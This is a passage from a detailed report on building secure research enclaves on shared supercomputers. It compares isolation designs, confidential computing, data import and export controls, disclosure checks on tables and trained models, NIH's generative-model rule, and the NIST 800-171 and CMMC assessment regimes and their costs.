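| Continuous writing from ten nodes, one process each | 3.8 GiB per second | 3.4 GiB per second |
| Continuous writing from 80 nodes, ten processes each | 9.2 GiB per second | 6.0 GiB per second |
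| Median time to analyse one night's sleep recording | 213.5 seconds | 220 seconds |

The writing tests used different encryption software. For a single node, GWDG used an encrypted container file, which several nodes cannot safely write to at once. The larger tests encrypted each file separately, using one program for the ten-node test and another for the 80-node test.

The sleep test is the most useful guide for a medical group. Nolte and colleagues used neural networks to classify sleep stages in 100 recordings of brain, eye, muscle and heart signals. The secure workflow was slower for 79 per cent of the recordings, equal for 4 per cent and faster for 17 per cent, so ordinary variation in the cluster's speed was often larger than the overhead. These figures exclude the time spent encrypting and uploading the input.

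A job that writes a lot of data from one node would slow down much more. At the measured speeds, writing a terabyte takes about five and a half minutes in the ordinary workflow and 26 minutes in the secure one. Newer software may narrow this gap. In a separate test that kept the files in memory and used a newer Linux kernel, encrypted writing reached about 80 per cent of normal speed. However, GWDG could not yet run that kernel with its parallel file system.

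The design gives strong protection against an intruder who enters through a user's account, but little against an administrator who controls the image server and could build a secure image that records every key. A project member who becomes root on a secure node can also read the data there, although Nolte and colleagues argue that the member already has access to it.

GWDG has since worked on a version that is easier to use. *HPC-nativer 5-SAFE Trusted Research Environment (TRE) für skalierbare Medizinische Datenanalyse* (Quentin, Nolte and Kunkel, 2025) describes a graphical desktop that runs in a container as a Slurm job, with no internet access and a separate key for each file. Quentin and his colleagues acknowledge that an intruder with a previously unknown exploit could take a user's private key from memory, and they see no way to stop an approved researcher from recording her screen.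 In September 2025 they had finished the first version of the software but had not yet installed it on the cluster's compute nodes.

### Virtual clusters inside the job queue

SURF, which runs the Dutch national supercomputer, built its secure platform around virtual machines. *Secure Platform for Processing Sensitive Data on Shared HPC Systems* (Scheerman, Zarrabi and colleagues, 2021) describes how the platform worked on Cartesius, a machine with about 2,000 nodes. Statistics Netherlands holds detailed records on the Dutch population and already let researchers analyse them remotely, but its own computers were too small for some studies.

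The statistics office wanted to keep projects apart and stop researchers from taking data away. SURF therefore gave each project a virtual cluster, which it started as an ordinary Slurm job:

1. Slurm reserved the nodes, and software called PCOCC created virtual machines on them.
2. PCOCC gave the project its own virtual network and its own partition of the InfiniBand interconnect. The project could reach the file server and a few other necessary services, but no other project.
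3. A management server installed the software and created the users' accounts. Firewall rules then cut the virtual cluster off from that server.
4. Researchers signed in through the statistics office's remote desktop, which blocked copying and pasting. They submitted jobs to a second copy of Slurm inside their virtual cluster.
5. When the computation ended, SURF destroyed the virtual machines used for it, along with everything not saved on the secure file system.

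A virtual cluster that runs as a job would normally occupy its nodes for as long as anyone wanted to use it. To avoid this, SURF gave each project a small virtual machine that lasted for the whole project and was used for editing files and testing programs. Several of these machines could share a physical node. The virtual machines for heavy computation each took a full node, but SURF started them only on request.

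The virtual machines ran at 92 to 98 per cent of normal speed in tests of memory, computation and communication between nodes. Reading from the parallel file system was also close to normal speed, but write speed fell from 98 per cent of normal on one node to 65 per cent on two and 55 per cent on eight. Scheerman and colleagues did not know why, but they note that eight nodes could still write more than 11 gigabytes a second, which is enough for most programs. The tests stopped at eight nodes, so they give little evidence about larger jobs.

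The extra computing power mattered more than these losses for at least one study. Researchers at Delft University measured how evenly migrants were distributed across small areas of the country. The work took four months in the statistics office's environment but a week on 24 nodes of the platform.

The main weakness is the host, the physical machine that runs the virtual ones. A user inside a virtual machine has to break out of it before she can attack anything else, which is harder than exploiting a shared kernel. But anyone with root on the host can normally read the memory of every virtual machine on it. Nolte and colleagues object that it is unclear how the virtual clusters in SURF's design stay safe if someone compromises the host. The design therefore suits a data owner who trusts the supercomputing centre and mainly worries about researchers and other projects.

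### Separate tenants on one supercomputer

The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) has separated the nodes of an entire institution, the Paul Scherrer Institute (PSI), from the rest of its supercomputer without using virtual machines. PSI's research cluster serves about 80 groups. *Infrastructure as a Service with Strong Tenant Separation on a Supercomputer* (di Maria, Gamboni and colleagues, 2025) explains that PSI had run out of space in its own data centre but still wanted to administer its own cluster. PSI initially needed about 100 ordinary nodes and ten nodes with four combined CPU-GPU chips each.

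CSCS had to give PSI's staff root access on their nodes without letting them affect anyone else. PSI also wanted to apply its own security rules to all its network traffic.

To hand over a node, CSCS labels it as PSI's in the management system. It then moves the node's switch ports (there may be four) onto a virtual network that only PSI uses. When the node starts, it loads a file with a PSI address and joins PSI's network. PSI's staff can then install Slurm, user accounts and other services much as they would at PSI. CSCS has automated these network changes, so it can add or remove nodes easily.

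CSCS could not let PSI use the supercomputer's management software directly, because a mistake could affect the entire machine. It therefore wrote Manta, a tool that lets PSI's staff restart nodes, change their software and read their logs, but only for nodes with PSI's label. The storage system could not separate tenants either, so CSCS bought PSI a dedicated Lustre file system, which PSI manages.

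PSI needed root access on its nodes before the network separation was complete. Until then, PSI and CSCS relied on an agreement about what PSI's staff could do and how CSCS would monitor them. This was a reasonable temporary measure between two institutions that knew each other well, but many data suppliers would not accept it for patient records.

Di Maria and colleagues report no measurements of overhead. The jobs run directly on the hardware and the switches keep the networks apart, so the loss of speed is probably small. CSCS still controls the management system, so PSI has to trust CSCS not to install altered software. CSCS expects the method to help with medical data. A second tenant project was under way in 2025.

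GWDG's design would fit a university with a few projects that can run finished programs without supervision. SURF's is better for researchers who need to explore their data, and it lets the data owner keep control of access. CSCS's makes sense for an institution large enough to employ its own cluster administrators. The heart disease study from earlier sections has only a professor and a postdoc. They will probably change their analysis many times, so they would find SURF's design much easier to use than GWDG's.

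### Confidential computing

In all three designs, someone who controls the right part of the system can still read the data while a job is running. Confidential computing tries to prevent this by having the processor encrypt a virtual machine's memory with a key it never exposes and block the host's operating system from reading that memory. An administrator can still start and stop the virtual machine but can copy its memory only in encrypted form.

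Nolte and colleagues hope that such features will eventually let different groups share a node safely. They also warn that protecting a running program is not enough, because researchers still need a secure way to upload data and deliver keys.

#### Attestation

A project should not send its key to a machine just because an administrator says that it is protected. Before releasing the key, the project's key service can ask the processor for evidence. This step is called attestation, and it usually works as follows:

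1. When the virtual machine starts, the processor calculates a hash, a short fingerprint, of the software that it loads.
2. The key service sends the virtual machine a new random number.
3. The processor produces a report with the hash, the random number, its firmware version and a public key from the virtual machine. It signs the report with a key that the service can trace back to the manufacturer.
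4. The key service checks the signature and compares the hash and firmware version with its approved list. The random number shows that nobody is replaying an old report.
5. If everything matches, the service encrypts the storage key with the virtual machine's public key. Only that virtual machine can decrypt it.

Some recent data-centre GPUs can produce a similar signed report, which the service should also check. Otherwise, the job will send its data to an unverified device. The processor and the GPU then encrypt the traffic between them.

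Attestation would remove much of GWDG's dependence on its image server. If an administrator altered the image, the hash would change and the key service would not release the key. But the hash only identifies which software started, so approved software with a security flaw will still pass the check.

#### Cost

The loss of speed depends on how much data a job moves into and out of protected memory. These transfers take longer, while calculations inside the processor or GPU usually run at close to their normal speed. A program that loads a model once and then computes for hours may lose little, but one that constantly sends images to the GPU can lose much more.

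Jobs that run across several nodes are harder to protect. On an ordinary cluster, network cards read and write a job's memory directly, which is one reason the interconnect is so fast. Memory encryption often prevents this, so the data must pass through an extra, unprotected area of memory, and the software must encrypt them first to keep them secret. A centre should measure how much this slows its own programs before it promises this protection to researchers.

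It also needs suitable processors and GPUs, which many existing clusters lack, and staff to maintain the list of approved software. Every security update changes the hash. If nobody adds the new hash to the list, jobs will stop receiving their keys.

#### Physical attacks

Confidential computing is weaker against someone who can open the server. In 2025 researchers published several attacks that place a small, inexpensive device between a processor and its memory modules. Some server processors encrypt the same data at the same address the same way each time, so the researchers could work out secrets the processor was handling by watching for repeated patterns.

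Some attacks have recovered the key that signs attestation reports. An attacker with that key can forge a report from an unprotected machine, and the project's key service will then send that machine the storage key. Processor manufacturers generally say that their memory encryption does not cover such attacks.

Confidential computing is still useful to a university, because most intruders are remote and cannot touch the hardware. The university should keep the servers in a locked room, record who enters, and require two people for any work inside a machine. For a satellite such as FRIDGE, the supercomputer's host controls that room, so the TRE would need to trust the host's physical security even if every processor passed attestation.

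## Moving data in and results out

Researchers have to bring data and software into even a well-isolated enclave and take results out. Mistakes when importing data tend to leave a copy outside the enclave. Exporting a harmless-looking table or a trained model can reveal something about a person in the data.

### Bringing data in

The safest route runs directly from the supplier to the enclave. If a postdoc downloads genomes to her laptop and then uploads them, the laptop keeps a copy that none of the enclave's controls cover. The University of California, Riverside, therefore bans laptops, office computers, external drives and ordinary campus servers as stopping points. UCR Research Computing's *Secure Enclave Data Ingress & Decryption Protocol* (2026) gives the procedure:

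1. A user whom the data agreement names signs in with two-factor authentication to a bastion host, a guarded machine through which all users enter.
2. From there she connects to a transfer node, which the university monitors closely.
3. She starts the download from the supplier over an encrypted channel, and the files go straight into the project's encrypted storage.
4. The supplier telephones the decryption passphrase to the university's information security lead, who keeps it in an approved password manager.
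5. The two of them decrypt the files together inside the enclave.

An intruder who copies the encrypted files in transit cannot open them, because the passphrase is sent separately. Riverside's computing staff may download the data for a professor only if her application to the federal agency names them. This rule can cause delays, but it keeps people the supplier has not approved from handling the data. Riverside's enclave stores its data in Google's cloud, but a campus cluster could follow the same procedure with a transfer node inside its boundary.

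The data manager should then check that the files arrived intact. Suppliers often publish a checksum for each file, a short string calculated from the contents that changes if any byte does. She recalculates the checksums inside the enclave and compares them with the published ones. Downloading 15 terabytes of genomes takes about three hours and twenty minutes at 10 gigabits a second. A single program reading 500 megabytes a second then needs more than eight hours to calculate the checksums, so it makes sense to run several at once. The checksums are worth keeping because staff closing the project can use them to find renamed copies in other directories.

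Some rules also require data to be de-identified before they enter the enclave. University Hospital Essen does this for all patient data (Schmidt, Schlötterer et al., 2022, *Towards a trustworthy, secure and reliable enclave for machine learning*). Its enclave sits outside the hospital's network, behind a firewall, and staff copy de-identified records into it on demand. The hospital wanted researchers to explore data freely, but using identifiable records would have required an ethics vote each time, which Schmidt and colleagues describe as a de facto ban on exploratory studies.

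Essen's staff consider the de-identified records to be outside the laws that protect patient data. Other hospitals should be wary of assuming the same, because under European law a record without a name is still personal data if someone could reasonably identify the patient, perhaps from a rare diagnosis and an admission date. Essen still keeps strong security on the enclave because its staff recognise that someone could misuse the data.

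De-identification also makes it harder to add new records for the same patients later. The hospital usually solves this by replacing each record number with a random code and keeping the list that links the two. It can then send next year's test results under the same codes without ever giving the enclave the list.

### Bringing software in

Most researchers expect to install R or Python packages from the internet whenever they need them. This is risky in an enclave because a package runs with the permissions of the person who installed it. A malicious package could read that person's patient table and send it to any address the network allows.

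Duke's Protected Network blocks most outside connections but allows some to vetted software repositories. Some of these connections go through a proxy, a server that fetches files for machines inside the network and only from approved addresses. DeLong and colleagues say the security office will also consider letting a project use the proxy for other purposes, such as scheduled downloads from a data provider.

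A proxy needs careful rules because a program can hide data in the web addresses it requests. A package mirror, a copy of the repository inside the boundary, avoids this problem because researchers' machines never contact the outside. Neither a proxy nor a mirror makes a bad package safe, so staff still need to scan the packages they admit.

Duke's health system runs a separate environment for clinical data, called PACE, with a stricter procedure for installing software. Developers work outside PACE, where they can use the internet, to build a container with all the necessary software. After the researchers confirm that the container suits their project and it receives a further approval, an automated system installs it in PACE, where it can use only the health system's own storage. To update a package, the team changes the container outside PACE and repeats the process.

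This means researchers do not need to reach public repositories from inside PACE. Discovering a missing package halfway through an analysis is inconvenient, so teams should test their containers on artificial data first. Essen lets researchers install software themselves, which is easier to justify there because direct identifiers have already been removed from the patient data.

### Getting a result out

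Researchers in an enclave often agree not to remove data about individuals, but the agreement alone does not prevent them from downloading it. The US health department's inspector general raised this problem in an audit of All of Us, NIH's large programme of genomes and health records. According to FedTech's *Why Agencies Handling Genomic Data Need Identity-Focused Access Governance* (2026), the audit recommended technical safeguards against downloading participant-level data, and NIH agreed.

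The part of Duke's Protected Network that serves social scientists has such a safeguard. Ordinary researchers see a remote desktop with copying and pasting turned off, and they cannot remove files. Only data stewards, usually the professor or a data manager, can connect in a way that allows it, and they must use a computer that the university manages. In PACE, results leave through what Duke calls an "honest broker", an administrative process that applies the regulations and data use agreement to the particular data a researcher wants to take out. (In health research the term often means a neutral person who de-identifies records before researchers receive them.)

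British TREs check everything. DARE UK's *GRAIMATTER developing guidelines for the safe deployment of artificial intelligence models* explains that no file may leave until TRE staff have checked it. *Machine learning models, trusted research environments and UK health data* describes the usual outputs as summary results, graphs and tables, which go through both automatic and manual checks. A typical request works as follows:

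1. The researcher puts the files in an outgoing folder and explains what each one shows, how many people are behind each number and which code produced it.
2. Software looks for small counts, forbidden file types, hidden columns and unusually large files.
3. A trained checker reads the files and approves them, refuses them or asks for changes.
4. The system releases the approved files. The researcher cannot release them herself.
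5. The log records who asked, who approved and when, and keeps a copy of each file.

#### Small cells and differencing

Suppose the heart disease study wants to publish this table, and the enclave does not allow counts between 1 and 9.

| Age | Patients | Had a cardiac arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 64 | 3 |
| 40 to 59 | 212 | 27 |
| 60 and over | 324 | 58 |
| All | 600 | 88 |

The count of 3 is too small. A reader who knows that a young colleague collapsed last year may recognise her as one of the three, and can then link other details in the paper to her. Hiding the number does not help, because readers can subtract the other counts from the total (88 − 27 − 58 = 3). The checker could ask the team to merge the first two rows, which gives 276 patients under 60, of whom 30 had a cardiac arrest.

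A large count can also disclose information about an individual. If all 64 patients under 40 had carried the same dangerous gene variant, anyone who knew that a friend under 40 was in the study would learn that he carried it.

Differencing combines two tables that are safe separately. Suppose the team publishes the merged figures in March. In April one patient under 60 withdraws from the study, and the team publishes a corrected table with 275 patients and 29 cardiac arrests. Both tables satisfy the rule, but anyone who knows who withdrew can subtract one from the other and learn that this person had a cardiac arrest.

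A checker can catch this only by comparing the new table with earlier ones, including those from other projects that use the same records, so the log should keep the files themselves. Even so, nobody can compare every pair of tables, and some related figures may come from outside the enclave.

Duke has worked on a more systematic method for records of US government employees. Researchers start with synthetic data, which are artificial records that resemble the real ones, then ask a verification server whether their results would hold in the real data. Each answer reveals a little about the real records, so the design gives researchers a limited budget measured in ε (epsilon), the measure of privacy loss in differential privacy.

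Differential privacy adds random noise so that one person's record can have only a limited effect on a result. In its simplest form, adding or removing one record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε, or about 2.7 when ε is 1. In Duke's design, each new comparison uses up part of a total ε budget, and the server stops answering when the budget runs out. Repeating an earlier comparison uses none of it because the answer reveals nothing new. When DeLong and colleagues described the design in 2017, Duke had not yet built the part that enforces the budget.

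#### How long review takes

Enclaves rarely publish how long their reviews take or how often they refuse a request. Kavianpour, Sutherland and colleagues (2022), in *Next-Generation Capabilities in Trusted Research Environments*, contacted 73 operators and interviewed 22 of them under a nondisclosure agreement. They found that operators had mature processes for observational studies using classical statistics, which suggests most checkers know how to handle a table like the one above. A professor with a conference deadline should still ask the enclave for its typical waiting time and whether a rejected file returns to the back of the queue.

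### What a trained model can reveal

A trained model is much harder to check than a table. It may consist of millions of numbers, none of them obviously about a patient, so a checker who sees nothing disclosive in it learns very little about whether it is safe. *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) found that TREs had no mature processes for these models and relied partly on manual checks that were probably inadequate.

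Some models contain training data fairly directly. A support vector machine, a common type of classifier, stores some of its training records to make predictions. A decision tree uses a series of questions to sort patients into groups, and its usual default settings allow a group of one, which is a small cell like the 3 in the table. A dishonest researcher could also hide records in a model.

Neural networks can memorise training records less visibly. A language model trained on clinic letters may memorise an unusual letter and reproduce the rest of it when a user types the opening words. Training for too long on too few records makes this more likely.

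#### Membership inference

An attacker can sometimes learn that a person's record was in the training data without extracting the record itself, which is called membership inference. Suppose a hospital publishes a model trained on its HIV clinic's patients to predict who will miss appointments. An insurer who already knows a man's age, postcode and prescriptions enters them into the model. Models often assign higher confidence to predictions for records they were trained on. If the confidence is unusually high for this man, he was probably a patient at the clinic.

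High confidence could also mean that his case is simply easy to predict. A method called LiRA allows for this by training many similar models, some with his record and some without, and calculating a likelihood ratio:

ratio = likelihood of this confidence if his record was used ÷ likelihood if it was not

If about 60 per cent of the models with his record are this confident, but only 3 per cent of those without it are, the ratio is roughly 20. That ratio doesn't prove he was a patient, but an insurer who first put the chance at 1 per cent should raise it to about 17 per cent. For some unusual patients, the ratio can be high enough to leave little doubt.

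### British tests for models leaving a TRE

GRAIMATTER, a British project, drew up recommendations for releasing trained machine learning models from TREs. DARE UK's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* groups them into steps before a research project, during it and when the model is released. They cover software for measuring disclosure risk, technical and legal controls, and training for staff and researchers (Jefferson, Cole and colleagues, 2022, *GRAIMatter*). The team published a draft in September 2022, along with a first set of simulated attacks that TREs could run on a model.

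Those attacks developed into SACRO-ML, a free software package. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) describes how the package tests a model before and after training.

Before training, the package compares the researcher's settings with limits that the TRE has chosen. For example, it might warn her that her decision tree allows groups of one. This warning can save weeks of computing on a model that the TRE would never release. Where it can, the package trains the model with differential privacy. It also detects if she changes a setting after training without retraining the model.

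After training, it attacks the model in three ways:

- **LiRA** estimates what a skilled outsider could learn about membership.
- **A worst-case membership attack** uses the researcher's own lists of which records she trained on and which she kept back for testing. No real attacker is likely to know this much, so the result gives an upper limit on the risk.
- **An attribute attack** takes a record with one value missing, such as smoking status, and tries every possible value to see which makes the model most confident.

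Any useful model of lung cancer will help someone guess who smokes, so the package compares the attribute attack's results on training and test records. It divides the share of training records it guesses correctly by the share of test records it guesses correctly. If those shares are 12 per cent and 8 per cent, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio above 1 suggests that the model reveals something about its training patients in particular, as well as general medical knowledge.

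Smith and colleagues object to judging a model by its average risk, as machine learning researchers often do. A checker would not approve a table because its cells are safe on average, and a model with a low average risk can still expose five patients out of 10,000. They also worry about future attacks, because a TRE cannot recall a model once it has left. The worst-case test is a sensible response, although a strict TRE could refuse models that no real attacker could exploit.

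The pre-training checks support only certain types of model, mainly decision trees, random forests, support vector machines and some neural networks. The attacks can also use saved predictions, so they cover more types. But Smith and colleagues do not report how often models from working TREs fail these tests, so it is hard to predict how many a TRE would refuse.

Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How to safely RELEASE-AI models*, extend this work into a framework for the whole life of a project. They sort projects into tiers by how likely an attack is and how serious a leak would be, so a model built on common blood tests might need less scrutiny than one built on psychiatric notes. The framework also includes adversarial testing before release and assigns each task to, for example, the researcher or the TRE operator.

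Practice has been slow to follow. *Disclosure control of machine learning models from trusted research environments (TRE)* (Mansouri-Benssassi, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) reports that few trusted research environments (TREs) supported training models in 2023, partly because they lacked guidance on releasing trained models. UK LLC lets researchers ask to bring AI models in but does not currently let them take models out (UK LLC, 2025). *Machine learning models in trusted research environments* still describes checking models as a specialist activity, so a TRE without such a specialist is probably right to refuse to release them.

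### NIH's rule on generative models

NIH has taken a stricter position than the British framework for models trained on its controlled-access human genomic data. It issued notice NOT-OD-25-081 on 28 March 2025, under the title NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025). The notice treats generative AI models that approved users develop with the data, including the models' parameters, as "Data Derivatives". The terms of the data agreement therefore apply to the model as well as the genomes:

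- Approved users may continue to develop generative models if NIH has approved that use.
- They may share a model or its parameters only with collaborators who are also approved users.
- They may not keep the model or its parameters after the project closes.
- They may ask to renew an expiring project so that they can go on using the model until NIH issues further guidance.

Researchers also may not enter controlled-access data into public generative AI tools. For example, a postdoc who pastes a participant's variants into a public chatbot to ask what they mean breaks the agreement.

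The notice applies these rules to generative models and does not discuss ordinary classifiers. A team that wants to publish a classifier trained on the same genomes should ask NIH first, because the agreement's general ban on sharing data derivatives may still apply.

NIH does not appear to have replaced the notice. Its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), from 30 May, described the restriction as a temporary pause and asked for advice on preventing leaks. Comments closed on 16 July, and NIH has since published them. Its December 2025 draft policy on controlled-access data proposes no replacement. NIH's *Update to Standard Language for Developer Terms of Access* (2026), from April, covers people who build tools and repositories rather than do research. It requires them to destroy data derivatives when their access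 ends, but adds no rule specific to generative AI.

If the cardiology professor trains a generative model on her 5,000 genomes, she therefore cannot give it to the hospital unless the hospital's staff become approved users. When the project closes, she has to delete the model along with the data. She also has to delete the model's checkpoints, which are copies that training software saves every few hours in case a job fails. These can easily remain in scratch space or on a backup tape.

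### Whether this blocks reproducible science

Other scientists need to be able to test published results, which for an AI model often means running it. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers cannot reproduce results if trained models have to stay inside a TRE. NIH's rule goes further, because even the original team cannot rerun its model after closeout to answer a critic. The American Medical Informatics Association's *Response to RFI NOT-OD-26-023* (2026) asked NIH to explicitly support reproducible and secure AI development and to clarify whether data enclaves satisfy its policy.

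NIH introduced the pause because generative models may memorise and leak their training data. Participants gave their genomes on the understanding that NIH would control access, and publishing a model could permanently remove that control. Other researchers can still check the work if the team publishes its code, settings and list of datasets. They can apply for access to the same genomes and retrain the model, or become approved collaborators and test the original before the project closes.

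This is a reasonable answer for a small model that takes a day to train. It is much weaker for one that took thousands of GPU-hours, because few critics have the computing resources to repeat the training. Retraining also rarely produces exactly the same model, so it cannot settle a dispute about why the original gave a particular patient the wrong result.

A better compromise would be to keep the model in an enclave after the project ends and let approved reviewers test it there. NIH's terms allow something close to this if the team keeps renewing the project, but somebody has to file the renewals and pay for the storage. The British approach of measuring each model's risk could eventually allow low-risk models to leave the enclave. For now, NIH has few published results from real genomic models to help it decide where to set the limit.

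## Proving that the controls work, and what that costs

Hospitals and federal agencies rarely inspect an enclave themselves. They usually rely on the university's own documentation of its system, sometimes with a score, and occasionally on an outside assessor who checks both. NIST SP 800-171 requires much the same controls whoever the sponsor is, but sponsors differ widely in how much proof they want.

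### What the university has to write down

The main document is the system security plan (SSP), which describes the enclave's boundary, its connections to other systems, and how the enclave meets each requirement. NIST's assessment guide divides the 110 requirements of revision 2 into 320 objectives. For example, the requirement to limit access to authorised users has six objectives. The university must identify its authorised users, the programs that act for them and the devices that may connect, and show that only these can access the system. Revision 3 has 390 objectives, according to CASC's guidance for computing centres.

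For each objective, the university records how it meets the objective or when it will. Assessors read the documents, interview staff and test the system. One requirement is to prevent leaks through shared resources, which on a cluster include GPU memory. The plan may state that the scheduler clears every GPU between jobs. Good evidence would be the clean-up script, a month of its logs, and an administrator who can explain what happens when a reset fails. A test in which one job fills the GPU's memory with a known pattern and the next job tries to read it would be even better.

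Gaps go into the plan of action and milestones, which, like the system security plan, needs constant revision. The Cyber AB (2026), the non-profit body that accredits assessors for the Defense Department's certification scheme, had to meet the same standard. Long after its assessment, it still had to review logs weekly, review access quarterly, and update network diagrams and inventories after every change. On a cluster that moves nodes in and out of a secure partition, as GWDG's does, a list of nodes can be out of date within an hour. The system security plan should describe the script that moves them and say where to find the current list.

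### Scoring an enclave out of 110

Defence contractors also have to report a score. The Defense Department's method starts at 110 and subtracts five, three or one points for each unmet requirement, depending on how much harm the gap could do. Enclaves can get partial credit only for two-factor authentication and encryption. On any other requirement, an enclave that misses one objective out of six loses all the points. The score can fall far below zero, and an enclave without a security plan cannot get one.

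Suppose an enclave has four gaps.

| Gap | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Staff do not scan for vulnerabilities | 5 |
| Administrators and remote users need two-factor authentication, but ordinary users on campus do not | 3 |
| Encryption works, but the software lacks federal validation | 3 |
| GPUs keep data from the previous job | 1 |
| **Score** | **110 − 12 = 98** |

This enclave would not pass, even with a score of 98. The department gives a conditional pass at 88 or above only if each remaining gap is worth one point, with an exception for unvalidated encryption. The university would first have to start scanning and extend two-factor authentication to everyone. Another enclave with 20 one-point gaps would score 90 and could pass conditionally, provided none of the gaps involved the few requirements that must be met before any pass. It would then have 180 days to close them all.

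These weights suit an office network better than a cluster. A cluster loses one point for leaving data in GPU memory, even though the next user of a shared node could then read another project's designs. It also loses one point for leaving stored data unencrypted. A supplier that receives only the total can't tell whether the missing points matter for its data, so it should also ask for the list of gaps.

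### Who checks the claims

NIH accepts the university's own attestation, with dated plans for closing any gaps. CASC reports that NIH also accepts compliance with revision 2, although NIH's policy points to revision 3. A university with defence contracts may therefore be able to use one set of evidence for both sponsors, but it should get NIH's agreement in writing.

British TREs can score themselves against SATRE and publish the result. One example is SATRE's *Health Informatics Centre Trusted Research Environment (HIC-TRE), University of Dundee*, in which the centre gives itself between 0 and 2 for each item, often with a reason. Its answers are unusually frank:

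- It scores 0.5 for its process for applying security updates, which is mandatory, because the process still needs automating.
- It scores 1 for closing projects, because staff do not always follow the procedure exactly.
- It scores 1 for governance resources, because one dedicated person is not enough, especially with new technologies such as AI.
- It scores 0 for rehearsing its response to an incident.

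A hospital could learn more from this page than from many certificates, because the page shows the hospital what to ask about. SATRE also sets no minimum total score for winning a contract, so an operator has less reason to hide a weakness. But a less honest operator could award itself full marks, and a reader of the published scores could not tell.

The Defense Department intended to have outside assessors check security controls for much of its sensitive work. Its scheme, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), has three levels, and level 2 covers most contracts involving CUI.

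| | NIH data | SATRE | CMMC level 2 now | CMMC level 2 as planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | The university | The TRE operator | The university, with some government checks | An accredited outside firm, for most CUI contracts |
| How often | When researchers apply for or renew access | No fixed interval | Every three years, with a yearly affirmation | Every three years, with a yearly affirmation |
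| Open gaps | Acceptable with dates | Visible as low scores | Limited, with 180 days to close them | Limited, with 180 days to close them |
| Who sees the result | NIH | Anyone, if the operator publishes it | The Defense Department | The Defense Department |

### The suspension of CMMC's outside assessments

The department established CMMC in 2020. Its contractors already had to meet NIST SP 800-171, but according to The Cyber AB, many were not doing so and were misreporting their compliance. The first phase of CMMC began on 10 November 2025 and required only self-assessments. In the second phase, due on 10 November 2026, contractors would have needed an outside assessment to win level 2 contracts.

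The Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, suspended the second phase on 13 July 2026 but kept the self-assessments. According to Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*, the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, blamed "prohibitive compliance costs" and bureaucracy, especially for small businesses. She gave a task force 60 days to review the whole programme.

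An accompanying memo required agencies to remove outside assessments from open solicitations. Pillsbury's *DoD CMMC Phase II* explains that officers were to remove them from existing contracts before the next option period or at the next routine modification. On 3 September the department also issued a class deviation, which changes the contract rules for all its contracting officers. Washington Technology's *CMMC's Phase 2 suspension locked in with binding regulation* (2026) points out that reversing the deviation is more involved than lifting a suspension.

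The task force received more than 1,100 written responses, and over half of the respondents wanted a pause and some reform, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. In September, Davies described two early findings. The first was that a certificate records compliance at one moment without establishing security, and that its burden falls hardest on smaller companies. The second was that the scheme neglected the control systems on factory floors. By late October the task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

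At a House hearing on 18 November, small contractors focused on unclear labelling. Lyndon Lattie, who runs a five-person company, said the task force had concluded that clearer marking of CUI would do most to reduce the number of companies facing these costs. Another witness said engineering drawings are hard to split, so a supplier who needs one dimension may receive a whole protected drawing (MeriTalk). Better labelling would help universities too, because a project whose contract wrongly mentions CUI may end up in an enclave it doesn't need.

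For now, a university with a defence contract must still meet revision 2, score itself and have an official affirm the result every year. If it works as a subcontractor, it may also still need an outside certificate. In a summer survey by Redspin, a company that profits from such assessments, only 23.3 per cent of prime contractors were relaxing the requirement for their subcontractors (MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*). Canada plans to add outside assessments to some defence contracts from spring 2027, according to MLT Aikins' *New Cyber Security Certification For Defence Suppliers* (2026).

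### Why universities object

Universities say the standard fits them badly. In its August reply to the task force, CASC (2026) argues that revision 2 assumes people work on desktops and laptops in an office. CASC members who ask assessors how a control applies to a cluster get widely varying answers. A university may therefore have to pay an assessor for advice before it can design its enclave, and a different assessor may reject the design three years later.

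CMMC's rules also cover systems that protect CUI without holding any, such as the campus login service and the servers that collect security logs. Universities can't easily change these for a few defence projects, so some build a second login system for the enclave. CASC warns that the duplicate is likely to get less money and scrutiny than the original. Administrators also find it harder to follow one person's activity across both systems. If the second system is properly maintained, however, an intruder who takes over the campus login doesn't automatically get into the enclave.

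The standard also forbids split tunnelling, in which a computer connects to the enclave and to other networks at the same time. Researchers must therefore disconnect from the enclave before using the shared cluster or a public database. A laptop with both connections open could give an intruder a way in, so CASC goes too far in saying it sees no clear security benefit in the ban. But the risk is much smaller if the enclave sends only a picture of its desktop and blocks copying, so an exception for that design would be sensible.

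EDUCAUSE, an association for university technology, objects mainly to the paperwork. Cummings (2026), in *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*, says that managing and documenting compliance often costs more than the security measures themselves. He adds that dropping outside assessors would reduce universities' paperwork, but they would still have to pay for the controls and would face more risk of being sued over a self-assessment. EDUCAUSE therefore asked for a "safe harbor" for organisations that follow published guidance and document reasonable care.

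The assessors agree with some of this. The Cyber AB says that assessment advisers recommended particular wording to help it pass, and that much of its documentation did little to improve its security. It also favors letting assessors examine only what has changed since the last certificate. At present, a significant change to a certified system requires a full reassessment, which discourages contractors from improving their systems.

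### What an assessment costs

Published cost estimates range from under $20,000 to nearly $600,000, largely because they count different things. CASC quotes the COGR and federal programme figures in the table, and MeriTalk quotes those from the Small Business Administration.

| Source | Smaller organisation | Larger organisation | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| COGR survey of universities | $19,900 | About $212,600 | Spending on IT, preparation and training |
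| Federal estimate, self-assessment | $37,196 | $48,827 | Assessment over three years |
| Federal estimate, outside assessment | $104,670 | $117,768 | Assessment over three years |
| Small Business Administration, self-assessment | About $388,600 | Not applicable | Cost per certification, probably including much more than the assessment |
| Small Business Administration, outside assessment | $593,800 | Not applicable | Cost per certification, probably including much more than the assessment |
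| Quote to Lattie's five-person company | Just under $200,000 | Not applicable | Preparation, an outside assessor and any repairs |

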